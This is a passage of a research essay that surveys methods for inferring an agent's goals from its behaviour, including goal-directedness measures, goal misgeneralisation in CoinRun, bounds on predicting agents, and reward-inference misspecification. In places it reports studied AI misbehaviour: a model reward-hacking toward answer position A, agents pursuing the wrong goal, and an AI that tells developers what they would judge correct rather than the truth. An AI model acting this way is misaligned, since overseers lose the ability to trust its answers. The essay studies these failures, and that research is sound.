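Their first example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model predicts its moves with an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

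A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19 for the goal of getting it, because the sharpness β in MEG can be negative. The model then describes an anti-rational agent, one that prefers worse options. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, including minus one, leaves the score unchanged. So if Ruth turns left on 8 evenings out of 10, she scores 0.19 both for liking the left-hand route and for disliking it.

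They know about this and think it fits the measure's purpose, which is to estimate how likely it is that a system's success or failure was an accident. They treat which goal the system has as a separate question. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance. This correction works by reintroducing the assumption that the agent is competent. Ruth would then score 0.19 for liking the left-hand route and −0.19 for disliking it.

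Any agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the trivial goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goals only in terms of chosen outcomes, such as where the agent ends up or whether it gets the cheese. They remark that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. Restricting goals to outcomes is an assumption about what goals can be about, not about how the agent reasons. It would exclude a reward for turning left, but not a reward for standing at each point of the river path in turn.

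One experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how a goal can fit behaviour too closely even if it doesn't mention actions. An agent had to cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares from one top corner to the other, with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew it towards the edge. The researchers enlarged the target from one square to four and worked out the best policy for each size. As the target grew, the score for the true goal fell, because more policies did well by it and success was weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when they used an algorithm to find the utility function over positions that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always made for the nearest target squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal its policy was optimal for. Similarly, Ruth might have been happy with any quiet road and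 gone to the river because it was closest, but we would conclude that she wanted the river.

Means and ends are also hard to tell apart using MEG. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, it is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. An agent with plans for next week will therefore seem at least as goal-directed towards the state of things tomorrow. They welcome this result because it means that evidence of goals can be found without looking far into the future, but it also makes an agent's final goal harder to identify. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns of a similar difficulty with AI systems, which may behave helpfully because this serves some other objective.

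### Perfect rationality with free beliefs

How competent an agent's behaviour is depends on the map it is judged against. The agents in the grid experiments were given an accurate map, but a walker whose map is wrong may look foolish even though she is acting sensibly given what she believes. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask what follows if the observer may choose which map to attribute to the agent, as well as which goal.

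McGregor and colleagues give the observer the complete policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann did. To interpret the system, the observer imagines what McGregor and colleagues call a teleo-environment, which consists of an environment and an event in it that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the policy maximises the probability that success happens at least once. The teleo-environment represents what the system believes about its surroundings and what it wants from them, and it need not resemble the system's actual environment.

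This fixes the planner, since in the basic version every agent is perfectly rational. Yet McGregor and colleagues prove that for every deterministic policy there is a teleo-environment in which that policy is the only optimal one. We only need to imagine a world where any departure from the policy permanently removes all chance of success. Ruth would then turn left because she believes that a single right turn would ruin her life, and everything else she does would have the same kind of explanation. McGregor and colleagues thus get much the same result as Armstrong and Mindermann, but with perfect planners that have strange beliefs rather than planners that reason badly.

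They call this a no-go theorem of a sort, because it means we can't test whether a system is an agent by checking whether some goal and beliefs would make its behaviour optimal. They mention *Agents and Devices* as an approach that would have to overcome this difficulty. I think it can, up to a point. The theorem shows that a permissible interpretation always exists, not that it is short or likely. Ruth's superstition has to specify every turn she would ever take, so any score that penalises complex beliefs as well as complex goals, as Kosoy's does, would give it no advantage over stating her policy directly.

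McGregor and colleagues would probably not object to this. They doubt that anyone would find it useful to explain a real agent by such beliefs, and they list as a limitation that their framework gives no way to tell which of the permissible interpretations is better. They suspect the answer lies in bounded rationality, which they represent by asking whether a policy is the best within a restricted class, such as policies that need little memory. If they are right, we would need a view about an agent's cognitive limits to choose between interpretations.

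Even a sensible interpretation can fail to separate an agent's beliefs from its goals. Suppose Ruth needs to get one message to her sister and has sent a text that she thinks has a 90% chance of having arrived. If it did arrive, nothing she does now affects this goal, so she should choose her next step as if it had failed. An observer could say that she is nearly sure the text arrived but cares only about the case where it didn't, or that she is convinced it failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that the second kind of description is always available. If an interpretation is permissible now, it stays permissible after we update the beliefs it attributes to the agent on what the agent has seen and on the assumption that the agent has not yet succeeded, even if it has.

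### Are language models trying?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, applied a behavioural measure to real AI systems. They objected that earlier measures tended to confuse motivation with ability, since a model that does a task badly may not be trying or may simply not be able to do it. Their measure compares a model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

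GD = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random).

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, so even a weak model can score 1. A score of 0 means that it did no better than chance, and a negative score means that it did worse than chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. A random pair averages 15 cm, the model could have managed 16.8 cm, and its towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

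Everitt and colleagues tested each model's abilities separately to find out what it could have managed. In the tower task, each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with an error of around 10% each time. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors from this test to simulate, 10,000 times, how tall its towers would have been if it had measured just as carefully during the full task. In a second main task, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. In a third, it had to build those towers while the program sometimes changed its actions at random or interrupted it with a Wikipedia passage. The fourth combined all of these demands. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks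 and 30 runs of each task.

Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring, but the difference was too small to be certain. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a given pair of towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

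The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the scores measure something fairly stable. Two other tests produced similar orders, with a few exceptions among the Gemini models. One recorded whether a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling, and the other counted how often it measured a block when that was its only task. Everitt and colleagues note that counting measurements has a drawback, because language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. Twenty measurements in a row may show great persistence or, as with Ruth's left turns, only a habit.

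The Gemini models generally did better when they were led through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they did the full task, so conversation length alone did not explain their weaker results on the full task.

The method separates ability from effort only if a short task needs less motivation than a long one. If a model already makes less than full effort when it measures a single block, its lack of effort will look like a lack of ability, and its score will be too high. The models must also understand how the steps fit together, or poor planning will look like poor motivation. Everitt and colleagues state both assumptions and give evidence for them. They read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, though on three tasks the models needed a reminder that their first guess might not be the best. These are assumptions about cognition,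 but experiments can provide evidence for or against them.

Everitt and colleagues stated the goal in each model's instructions, so they didn't have to infer it. They measured how far the model pursued that goal, not whether it had others. They point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and to finish on time, which could conflict with measuring a block repeatedly. So a model that measures each block once may have little commitment to building towers, or it may be pursuing a goal of finishing quickly, and it would get the same score either way.

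## What can be inferred when only some of the behaviour has been seen?

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows an agent's complete policy, but Ruth's neighbours have watched her for only a few weeks of evenings. By Theorem 1, even her complete policy would not determine her goal. The evenings they have watched don't determine her policy either, because two walkers could take the same turns on every evening so far and different ones tomorrow.

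In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues give an example of the second gap. An AI assistant learns to book Alice's flights from two of her past bookings. Both times only one flight was non-stop, and she took it although it flew at night. The assistant assumes she picks the flight with the highest score and looks for scores that fit her choices. Alice's real scores are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. But scores of +1, −5 and +2 also fit, because the penalty for stops is large enough to decide both choices. An assistant that learned these scores would book her expensive flights at night.

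A third booking could distinguish Alice's real scores from the mistaken ones. Suppose she has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 5 and a night flight that costs 9. Her real scores for them are −5 and −12, so she takes the day flight. The mistaken scores are 5 and 11, so someone using them would predict that she takes the night flight.

### A coin at the end of the level

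In the best-known experiment on this gap, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which is the only reward in the game. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

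After training, the agents reached the coin reliably. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Their behaviour in training had fitted "get the coin" and "go right" equally well, but in the new levels it fitted only "go right". Langosco and colleagues call this **goal misgeneralisation**: an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

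The agents did pick up some of the moved coins. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also tested an agent on levels with an invisible coin. It earned almost the same reward as it did when the coin was visible, so it had probably run into most of its coins by accident.

The agent's behaviour could be explained by a goal of going right, but the agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time.

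In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had rewarded it correctly throughout, but had never required it to choose between colour and shape.

More varied training makes agents more likely to go for the coin. When the coin lay in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the resulting agents missed it much less often. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to produce an agent that went for coins anywhere. These results show how to train a better agent, but an observer who wants to know what an existing agent will do still has to move the coin and watch.

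### Later work on the same effect

The CoinRun agents were small networks playing an arcade game, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses them to explain how an AI system can learn the wrong lesson from its training data. Language models can make a similar mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was in position A learned to aim for that position instead of the correct answer.

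Some researchers have tried to prevent the effect. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, without any information about rewards there, and reports that it generalised correctly. Nothing in those levels showed whether the coin or the right-hand end earned the reward, so the agent's preference for the coin presumably came from the design of the learning algorithm.

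Training usually aims for a high average reward, which a few unusual levels hardly affect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead considers training that minimises the worst expected regret, so the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible result matter most. It proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive approximately successful training on average reward, but not on worst expected regret. In grid worlds, training on randomised levels still produced agents with the wrong goal. Regret-based methods did better, although they did not always find a policy that minimised the worst expected regret.

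Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how agents choose when their training leaves the choice open. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Most agents then had a second round of training, usually with a different object. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each pair.

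The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young assumed noisy rationality and used three quarters of the data to give each object a score. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. So an observer who has seen some of an agent's choices can often predict others by treating it as if it had preferences. Guessing which feature an agent prefers is less reliable. Shape generally mattered more than colour to these agents, whereas the agent that went for the yellow gem had preferred colour.

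### Bounds on behaviour in a new environment

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far an agent's behaviour in one environment restricts what it could do in another. They make four main assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a **world model**, which is a set of beliefs about what causes what. They don't claim that such a model literally exists inside it.
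- In the environment where we observe it, the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct. Bellot and colleagues call this **grounding**.
- The agent takes whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to its model.
- We can observe that utility, so we know what the agent is trying to achieve.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. In the population where the AI learned, the treatments worked as follows:

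| Patients | Share of all patients | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure | 40% | half | all |
| Poor blood pressure | 60% | a third | a third |

Overall, B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the AI prefers B. Now a hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. We can't tell which drug the AI will prescribe. B worked for everyone with good blood pressure, but the AI has never seen what happens when a drug changes the blood pressure of the other 60%. It might believe that B would then work for two thirds of that 60% and A for none, and so expect B to help 80% of all patients and A 20%. Or it might believe that A would work for all of that 60% and B for none, and so expect A to help 80% of all patients and B 40%. Both sets of beliefs fit everything the AI has seen and everything we have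 seen it do.

We can still limit the possibilities. Let Δ be the success rate that the AI expects from B minus the rate it expects from A, with everyone taking the second drug. Patients who would have had good blood pressure anyway contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to this difference. The others could contribute anything from −0.6 to +0.6, so

−0.4 ≤ Δ ≤ 0.8.

Without the data, the range would be −1 to 1, so the data have narrowed it. But the narrower range still includes both positive and negative numbers, so we can't rule out either treatment.

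In a case like this one, where the treatment doesn't itself affect blood pressure, Bellot and colleagues' first theorem implies that we can be sure of B only if

P_B(good pressure and success) − P_A(good pressure and success) > P(poor pressure).

The condition is exact, because if neither treatment beats the other by this margin, two world models fit the data and favour different treatments. If 90% of the original patients had had good blood pressure and the success rates in the table had stayed the same, the left side would be 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 and the right side 0.1. Δ would then lie between 0.35 and 0.55, so we could be certain that the AI would prescribe B. Prediction is safer when the new environment resembles situations that were common in the old one.

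The bounds also tighten if the AI is grounded in several environments, for example because it has seen the results of an earlier trial in which an experimenter changed some of the relevant conditions. But if we and the AI know only that something about blood pressure will be different, and not what, then Δ could be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the data.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the lowest possible value of Δ falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the AI notices only differences above a certain size, Δ has to exceed that size before we can rule out a treatment.

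We can infer almost nothing about some of an agent's beliefs. Suppose treatment B works for 60% of the women who receive it. The AI might believe that the treatment would have worked for all of these patients if they had been men, or for none of them. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's behaviour in the original environment is compatible with either belief. If our definition of fairness depends on such comparisons, we could therefore never conclude from this behaviour that the AI intends to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair.

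The fourth assumption is the most important one for inferring a goal. Suppose the AI has its own idea of health, which usually agrees with the outcome doctors measure. If at least 90% of patients with good blood pressure and a good measured outcome are also healthy by the AI's standard, Δ can't be lower than −0.64. If we know nothing about how the two standards are related, the lower limit is −1, and we can't predict which treatment the AI will choose.

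Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent's goal is known and that it chooses rationally, then ask what it might believe and do. Someone who wants to infer the goal has to reason in the other direction, starting from what the agent does. If the AI prescribed a treatment that the bounds had ruled out, we would know that one of the assumptions was false. But we could not tell from the prescription whether the AI had false beliefs about its original patients, a different goal, or a tendency to choose badly.

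### Does it help to know how the system thinks?

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes two programs that play noughts and crosses, one by looking ahead to find its best move and the other by looking up its moves in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The program that looks ahead still plays perfectly, while the one with the table loses to almost anybody. Someone could have predicted this from knowing how the programs worked, but not from only watching a thousand ordinary games. Comparing AlphaGo with and without its search makes the same point, but the difference is easier to see here.

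Bellot and colleagues' results support this argument. In their account, we remain uncertain about an agent after observing it because we don't know the mechanisms behind its decisions. They also show that knowing some of the causal structure of the agent's world model can tighten the bounds on what it will do.

A behaviourist about goals can accept all of this, because the two programs, like the two versions of AlphaGo, have different complete policies. Knowing how each program works helps us predict the part of its policy that we haven't seen, but how it works is not itself part of the policy.

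Both claims fit the evidence. The agents that go for the coin and those that go right behave differently once someone moves the coin, and the medical AIs with different world models prescribe different treatments. These cases show that an observer with limited data may need to know more than what an agent has done. They don't show whether a goal is anything more than a pattern in the agent's complete policy.

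Knowing something about a system's internals can also mislead us. The CoinRun network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level and that the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the estimates peaked just before the agent went through it. Anyone who took these estimates to represent the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

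An agent's history is another source of evidence. Brown and Young developed a method that predicts an agent's choices between new objects from the sequence of objects it trained on. The method uses a simplified model of how training changes preferences, and doesn't require examining the agent's network. So when behaviour alone isn't enough for a good prediction, the missing information need not come from the agent's cognition.

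### What more evidence can settle

More observation helps only if we choose situations in which the remaining explanations predict different behaviour. Moving the coin a few times revealed far more about the CoinRun agent's goal than watching it in another thousand levels with the coin on the right would have.

A test rarely leaves just one explanation. The agent that ran through the wall might have been going right or getting away from its starting point, which was always on the left. Starting it at the right-hand end would help to separate these explanations, but others would remain. Nobody can test them all, so at some point we have to prefer the simple ones, as we do when we predict that Ruth will turn left again tomorrow. This preference goes beyond the data, but it isn't a normative assumption, because it concerns only what the agent will do.

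Test results are sometimes hard to interpret. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) discuss an AI that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers see the same reports but have no measurement of sunshine. One AI might honestly give its best guess about the sunshine, while another gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be correct. As long as the developers' judgements are right, both AIs can earn full marks. Friedl and colleagues prove that when feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour, no training strategy is certain to produce the honest AI, even if the feedback is perfect during training.

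Suppose a gauge then jams, and the AI can tell but the developers can't. The honest AI and the other one may now give different answers. But the developers will probably think the honest answer is the mistake, unless they have another way to find out whether the sun was shining.

Even a complete record of behaviour can fit more than one explanation. Suppose we had watched the CoinRun agent in every possible level. It might want to go right and plan well. But Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent may fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar position, so it might instead want coins, recognise them only at the right-hand end, and always go there to look. Both explanations can produce the same behaviour in every level, so we could not choose between them from behaviour alone.

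Shah and colleagues offer a partial way to choose. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally define as learning it quickly with some further training. An agent that quickly learned to collect moved coins could probably already recognise them. But this tests how the agent responds to training, which we can't infer from its policy. A neural network and a lookup table with the same policy could respond quite differently, so the definition isn't purely behavioural, although Shah and colleagues don't require the agent to contain a representation of a goal.

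More data also can't distinguish an account from its negation. If we reversed Brown and Young's scores and assumed that the agents usually choose the worse object, the predictions would stay the same.

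## What goes wrong when the assumed way of reasoning is false, and can it be learned instead?

Most methods simply assume noisy rationality. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers can distinguish real human data from data generated by the standard planners, so the assumption is known to be false. The important questions are how much harm it does and whether a better assumption is worth the effort.

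### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues replaced some of the random error with two specific failings, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. They modelled the inconsistency as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the agent's impatience. If k = 1 and each step is a day, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only 110/2 = $55 today. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because 110/32 is about 3.44 and 100/31 is about 3.23. On day 30 it switches to the $100, because that money is now available immediately and the $110 is still a day away.

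In one scenario, Alice is looking for lunch. She ignores the nearer branch of a doughnut chain and takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, but then turns off into a second branch close to the café. This is poor planning whatever she likes, since someone who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer branch.

Evans and colleagues give each restaurant an immediate value, on arrival, and a delayed value one step later. Let a doughnut bring 10 at once and −8 afterwards, and the café 4 at once and 6 afterwards, so that the café is better overall by 10 to 2. (These numbers are invented.) The nearer branch is 3 steps from the start, the second branch 4, and the café 6. With k = 1, Alice values them like this:

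| | At the start | One step from the second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut branch | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.90 | behind her |
| Second doughnut branch | 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 | 10/2 − 8/3 = 2.33 |
| Vegetarian café | 4/7 + 6/8 = 1.32 | 4/4 + 6/5 = 2.20 |

So she sets off for the café and gives in at the last moment. Evans and colleagues call an agent like Alice naive, because she doesn't foresee this. Beth has similar tastes but foresees that she would give in, so she walks 8 steps to the café by a route that avoids the second branch. At that distance the café is still worth 4/9 + 6/10 = 1.04 to her, more than the nearest doughnut.

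Their program infers from Alice's path that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, or she would not have set off for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop. Her walk is therefore evidence that she prefers the café, even though it ended in the doughnut shop.

They also tested their program on three lunches by one agent, who ate at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once. A program that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers a taste for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Theirs, which does allow for it, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same lunches, 54% agreed, give or take 7 percentage points, which is hardly distinguishable from an even split. This is decent evidence that people don't just count visits, but weaker evidence that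 most of them put the doughnut visits down to temptation.

The richer planner explains Alice's path better than random error does, and an observer can check this by testing predictions. But predictions can't justify the next step, where Evans and colleagues take the undiscounted values as her preferences and therefore treat the doughnut as a lapse. Someone could accept every number in the table and still say that Alice prefers doughnuts, and that her intentions from a distance reflect how she likes to see herself.

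### Planners who stop thinking early

People also fail because planning is hard work and they do only some of it. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled an agent that searches for a plan until it has considered a random number of possible situations, carries out whatever partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The search is also slightly erratic. A program that observes the agent keeps guesses about its goal and current plan, and drops those that stop fitting the agent's behaviour.

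One of their tasks was a maze with doors, keys and three coloured gems, where each key can be used only once. An agent that wants the blue gem may use its first key too early and get stuck. If we assume the agent has limited search, the whole failure has one cause, which is that the agent didn't look far enough ahead. Under noisy rationality, we have to explain the same failure as a series of separate slips.

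Eight people judged the agent's goal at intervals in ten episodes, six of which involved bad or failed plans. The program's judgements correlated at 0.89 with the people's average, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumed noisy rationality. In one episode, the agent picked up a key, went on, and then turned back for another. At that point, the people's and the program's judgements switched from the yellow gem to the blue one. The noisily rational method's judgement stayed on yellow, because the method treats backtracking as a fairly likely random error.

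Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of an episode:

| Task | Possible goals | Limited search | Noisy rationality | Noisy rationality with advance information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Detecting computer intrusions | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

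The 33% and 5% in the fourth column are what guessing would give, because noisy rationality requires a complete policy for every possible goal, and in the larger tasks the computation never got that far. The method in the last column could concentrate on situations from the test episodes, which nobody could do in practice, and it usually ranked the true goal first more often than limited search did. So the table mostly shows that limited search takes less computation. In the maze it took 0.86 seconds per step on average, against 154. The comparison with human judges is stronger evidence that limited search is also a better account of how people plan.

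In most of these tests, the agents either planned perfectly or used the planner that the program assumed. The program also did reasonably well when they did neither. With five real people as the agents, for 30 episodes each, it ranked the right goal first in 79% of mazes and 73% of block puzzles. Its worst result was 43%, for simulated agents that judged their distance from the goal very crudely. Assuming the wrong planner made the program less accurate, but seldom drastically so. This is probably partly because it chose between only three gems or five words, so an error had to be fairly big to put the wrong one first.

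### Which wrong planners do no harm

A reward function can usually vary in far more ways than a choice between three gems. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked how wrong an observer can be about the planner and still be sure of inferring a good enough reward function. Their looser standard requires the inferred reward function to make the same policies optimal as the true one, and their stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

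An observer who assumes noisy rationality meets the looser standard if and only if, in every situation, the agent takes the best action more often than any other. The agent must also take every action occasionally, but this is mainly a technical condition. The agent's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern.

Say that Ruth has three ways home, and takes the river path on 60% of evenings, the street on 30% and the park on 10%. The observer infers that she prefers them in that order. She actually likes the park second best, but takes it less often than the street because its gate is easy to miss. The observer is still right that she likes the river best, so a machine that uses his ranking will open the river path for her. It will make a mistake only when the river floods and it has to choose between the street and the park.

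The stricter standard is much more demanding, because it requires the agent to actually be noisily rational, with mistakes that follow the exponential formula. The observer can be wrong only about the sharpness β, because changing it just rescales the rewards. An observer who assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal can't count on meeting even the looser standard if the agent's planner is anything else.

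Assuming noisy rationality therefore works despite mistakes of almost any kind, as long as they stay in the minority. It fails if a habit or a false belief sends Ruth left on most of the evenings when she would rather be home. Both 2024 papers also mention earlier work on observers who are wrong about which options an agent has, and report that such errors can have catastrophic results. Ruth's dead-end street would be such a case if an observer assumed that she knew it went through.

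### A discount rate that is wrong by 0.01

Neither standard allows any error in the discount factor, the weight given to the next step. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct factor would give nearly correct results, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not guaranteed.

Their first guess looks reasonable in an ordinary case. At the fork, Ruth can have an ice cream immediately, worth 10, or a view from the bridge in ten minutes. She chooses each equally often, so the two are worth the same to her when she decides. If her discount factor is 0.90 a minute, the view must be worth 10/0.90¹⁰, or about 28.7. An observer who assumes 0.91 gets 25.7, which is about a tenth too low. An observer who assumes 0.99 gets 11.1, and this error makes him mispredict her choice in another town, where the view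 is only two minutes away and the alternative is a treat worth 15. Ruth will go for the view, which is worth 23.2 to her at the fork, but he will expect her to take the treat because he thinks the view is worth only 10.8 to her there.

In this case a small error in the factor leads to a small error in the value. Things go wrong when rewards and costs nearly cancel, as they do in potential shaping. Ruth's factor is 0.90 again, and all she cares about is that the river path is worth 1 more to her than the street. The observer assumes 0.91. He looks for reward functions that explain her turns, and one that fits is this:

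- the river path is worth 1 more than the street;
- on reaching the bridge, Ruth loses 910;
- one step later, on leaving it, she gains 1,000.

At his discount factor, the gain is worth 0.91 × 1,000 = 910 when she reaches the bridge, so the two amounts cancel. His planner then produces exactly the turns he has seen, and more of the same observations would not make him doubt it. If a machine now uses this reward function to plan for Ruth with her real factor of 0.90, the gain is worth only 900. Crossing the bridge then has a net value of −10, and the river path is worth 1 − 10 = −9 relative to the street. The machine sends her down the street every evening because his discount factor was too high by 0.01.

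If the machine had also used 0.91, its error would have cancelled the observer's and it would have chosen the river. So the mistake can go unnoticed until someone corrects it in only one of them.

Skalse and Abate state the general result using a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies alike, 1 if they rank them in reverse order, and about 0.5 if they are largely unrelated, as most pairs are. If an observer assumes a discount factor that is wrong by any amount, he can't guarantee that the distance between the reward function he infers and the true one is below 0.5. The same is true if he is slightly wrong about where actions lead. Both results hold for perfectly optimal and noisily rational agents, provided that their actions make some difference to what happens next.

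They also prove that for any planner whose output changes smoothly with the reward function, including noisy rationality, two reward functions with nearly opposite rankings can produce arbitrarily similar policies. Suppose Ruth is nearly indifferent. With a sharpness of 1, she turns left on 50.5% of evenings if the river is better by 0.02, and on 49.5% if it is worse by 0.02. An observer whose estimate of this percentage is off by one point may get her preference backwards. That error could matter because we don't know that she hardly cares. As before, she might care a great deal and choose very carelessly.

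### Does a better planner give a better answer?

These are worst cases, and a single pair of strange reward functions is enough to produce them. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether steadily improving the assumed planner would steadily improve the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues start with their own worst case, which concerns actions that vary continuously, such as walking speed. For any set of observations and any assumed planner, there is another planner, almost indistinguishable from the first, that makes every observed action the most likely one but leads to a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible. The two planners differ only in the probabilities they assign to the exact actions observed. If the neighbours recorded Ruth walking at 1.312 metres per second, the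 second planner would make that speed especially likely, but not 1.313. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, and that seems right.

Their more hopeful theorem bounds the average error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D.

D measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over the situations the agent gets into. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity and is larger when the choice probabilities depend more sharply on the reward. The bound on the expected squared error is proportional to D. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the bound is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2.

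Roughly, the condition rules out reversals. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition. They also report that small errors in the planner did not cause large errors in the inferred reward in experiments with simulated biases and real human players, using grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game.

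Skalse and Abate make two objections that seem fair. They call Hong and colleagues' condition opaque and say the paper doesn't settle whether we should normally expect it to hold. They also object to measuring error by the difference between two sets of reward values. Doubling every reward changes the values a lot without changing the preferences, and two sets of very small values can be close together yet represent opposite preferences.

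The theorems are still compatible. The log-concavity condition implies that very different rewards lead to noticeably different behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer needs a guarantee of this kind to ensure that small errors in the policy never cause large errors in the reward. He can't have that guarantee if the reward function could be anything, but he may have it if the function comes from a limited family. Without a special reason, nobody would suppose that Ruth feels a loss of 910 and a gain of 1,000 on a footbridge, and an observer who refused to consider such feelings would have avoided the mistake.

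Skalse and Abate make a similar point about goals that reward only one particular step, such as picking up a gem. A wrong discount factor then does no harm, because it no longer affects which policies are best. But the observer has to be right that the true reward function belongs to the family he has chosen, so the weaker assumption about the planner requires a stronger one about the goal.

*Human irrationality* compares the harm an agent's irrationality does to reward inference with the harm done by misunderstanding that irrationality. When the inference program was given the correct type and degree of irrationality, some irrational agents revealed more about their rewards than rational ones did, and others revealed less. For example, if Ruth makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, how often she makes them shows how much she likes the river, which her choices would never show if she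 were perfectly rational.

The program then had to treat every agent as noisily rational with a fixed sharpness. In small random environments and in a simulated car, this made its inferences far worse than any of the irrationalities had. For example, an agent that can see at most four steps ahead goes to a poor reward nearby because it doesn't see a much better one further off. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. We would learn more from watching a biased person whose bias we understood than from watching a sensible person whose reasoning we misunderstood.

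### Learning the planner from data

If assuming a false planner does so much harm, perhaps we should learn the true one instead. To do that, a learner needs more than a single policy, because by Theorem 1 every reward function fits that policy with some planner.

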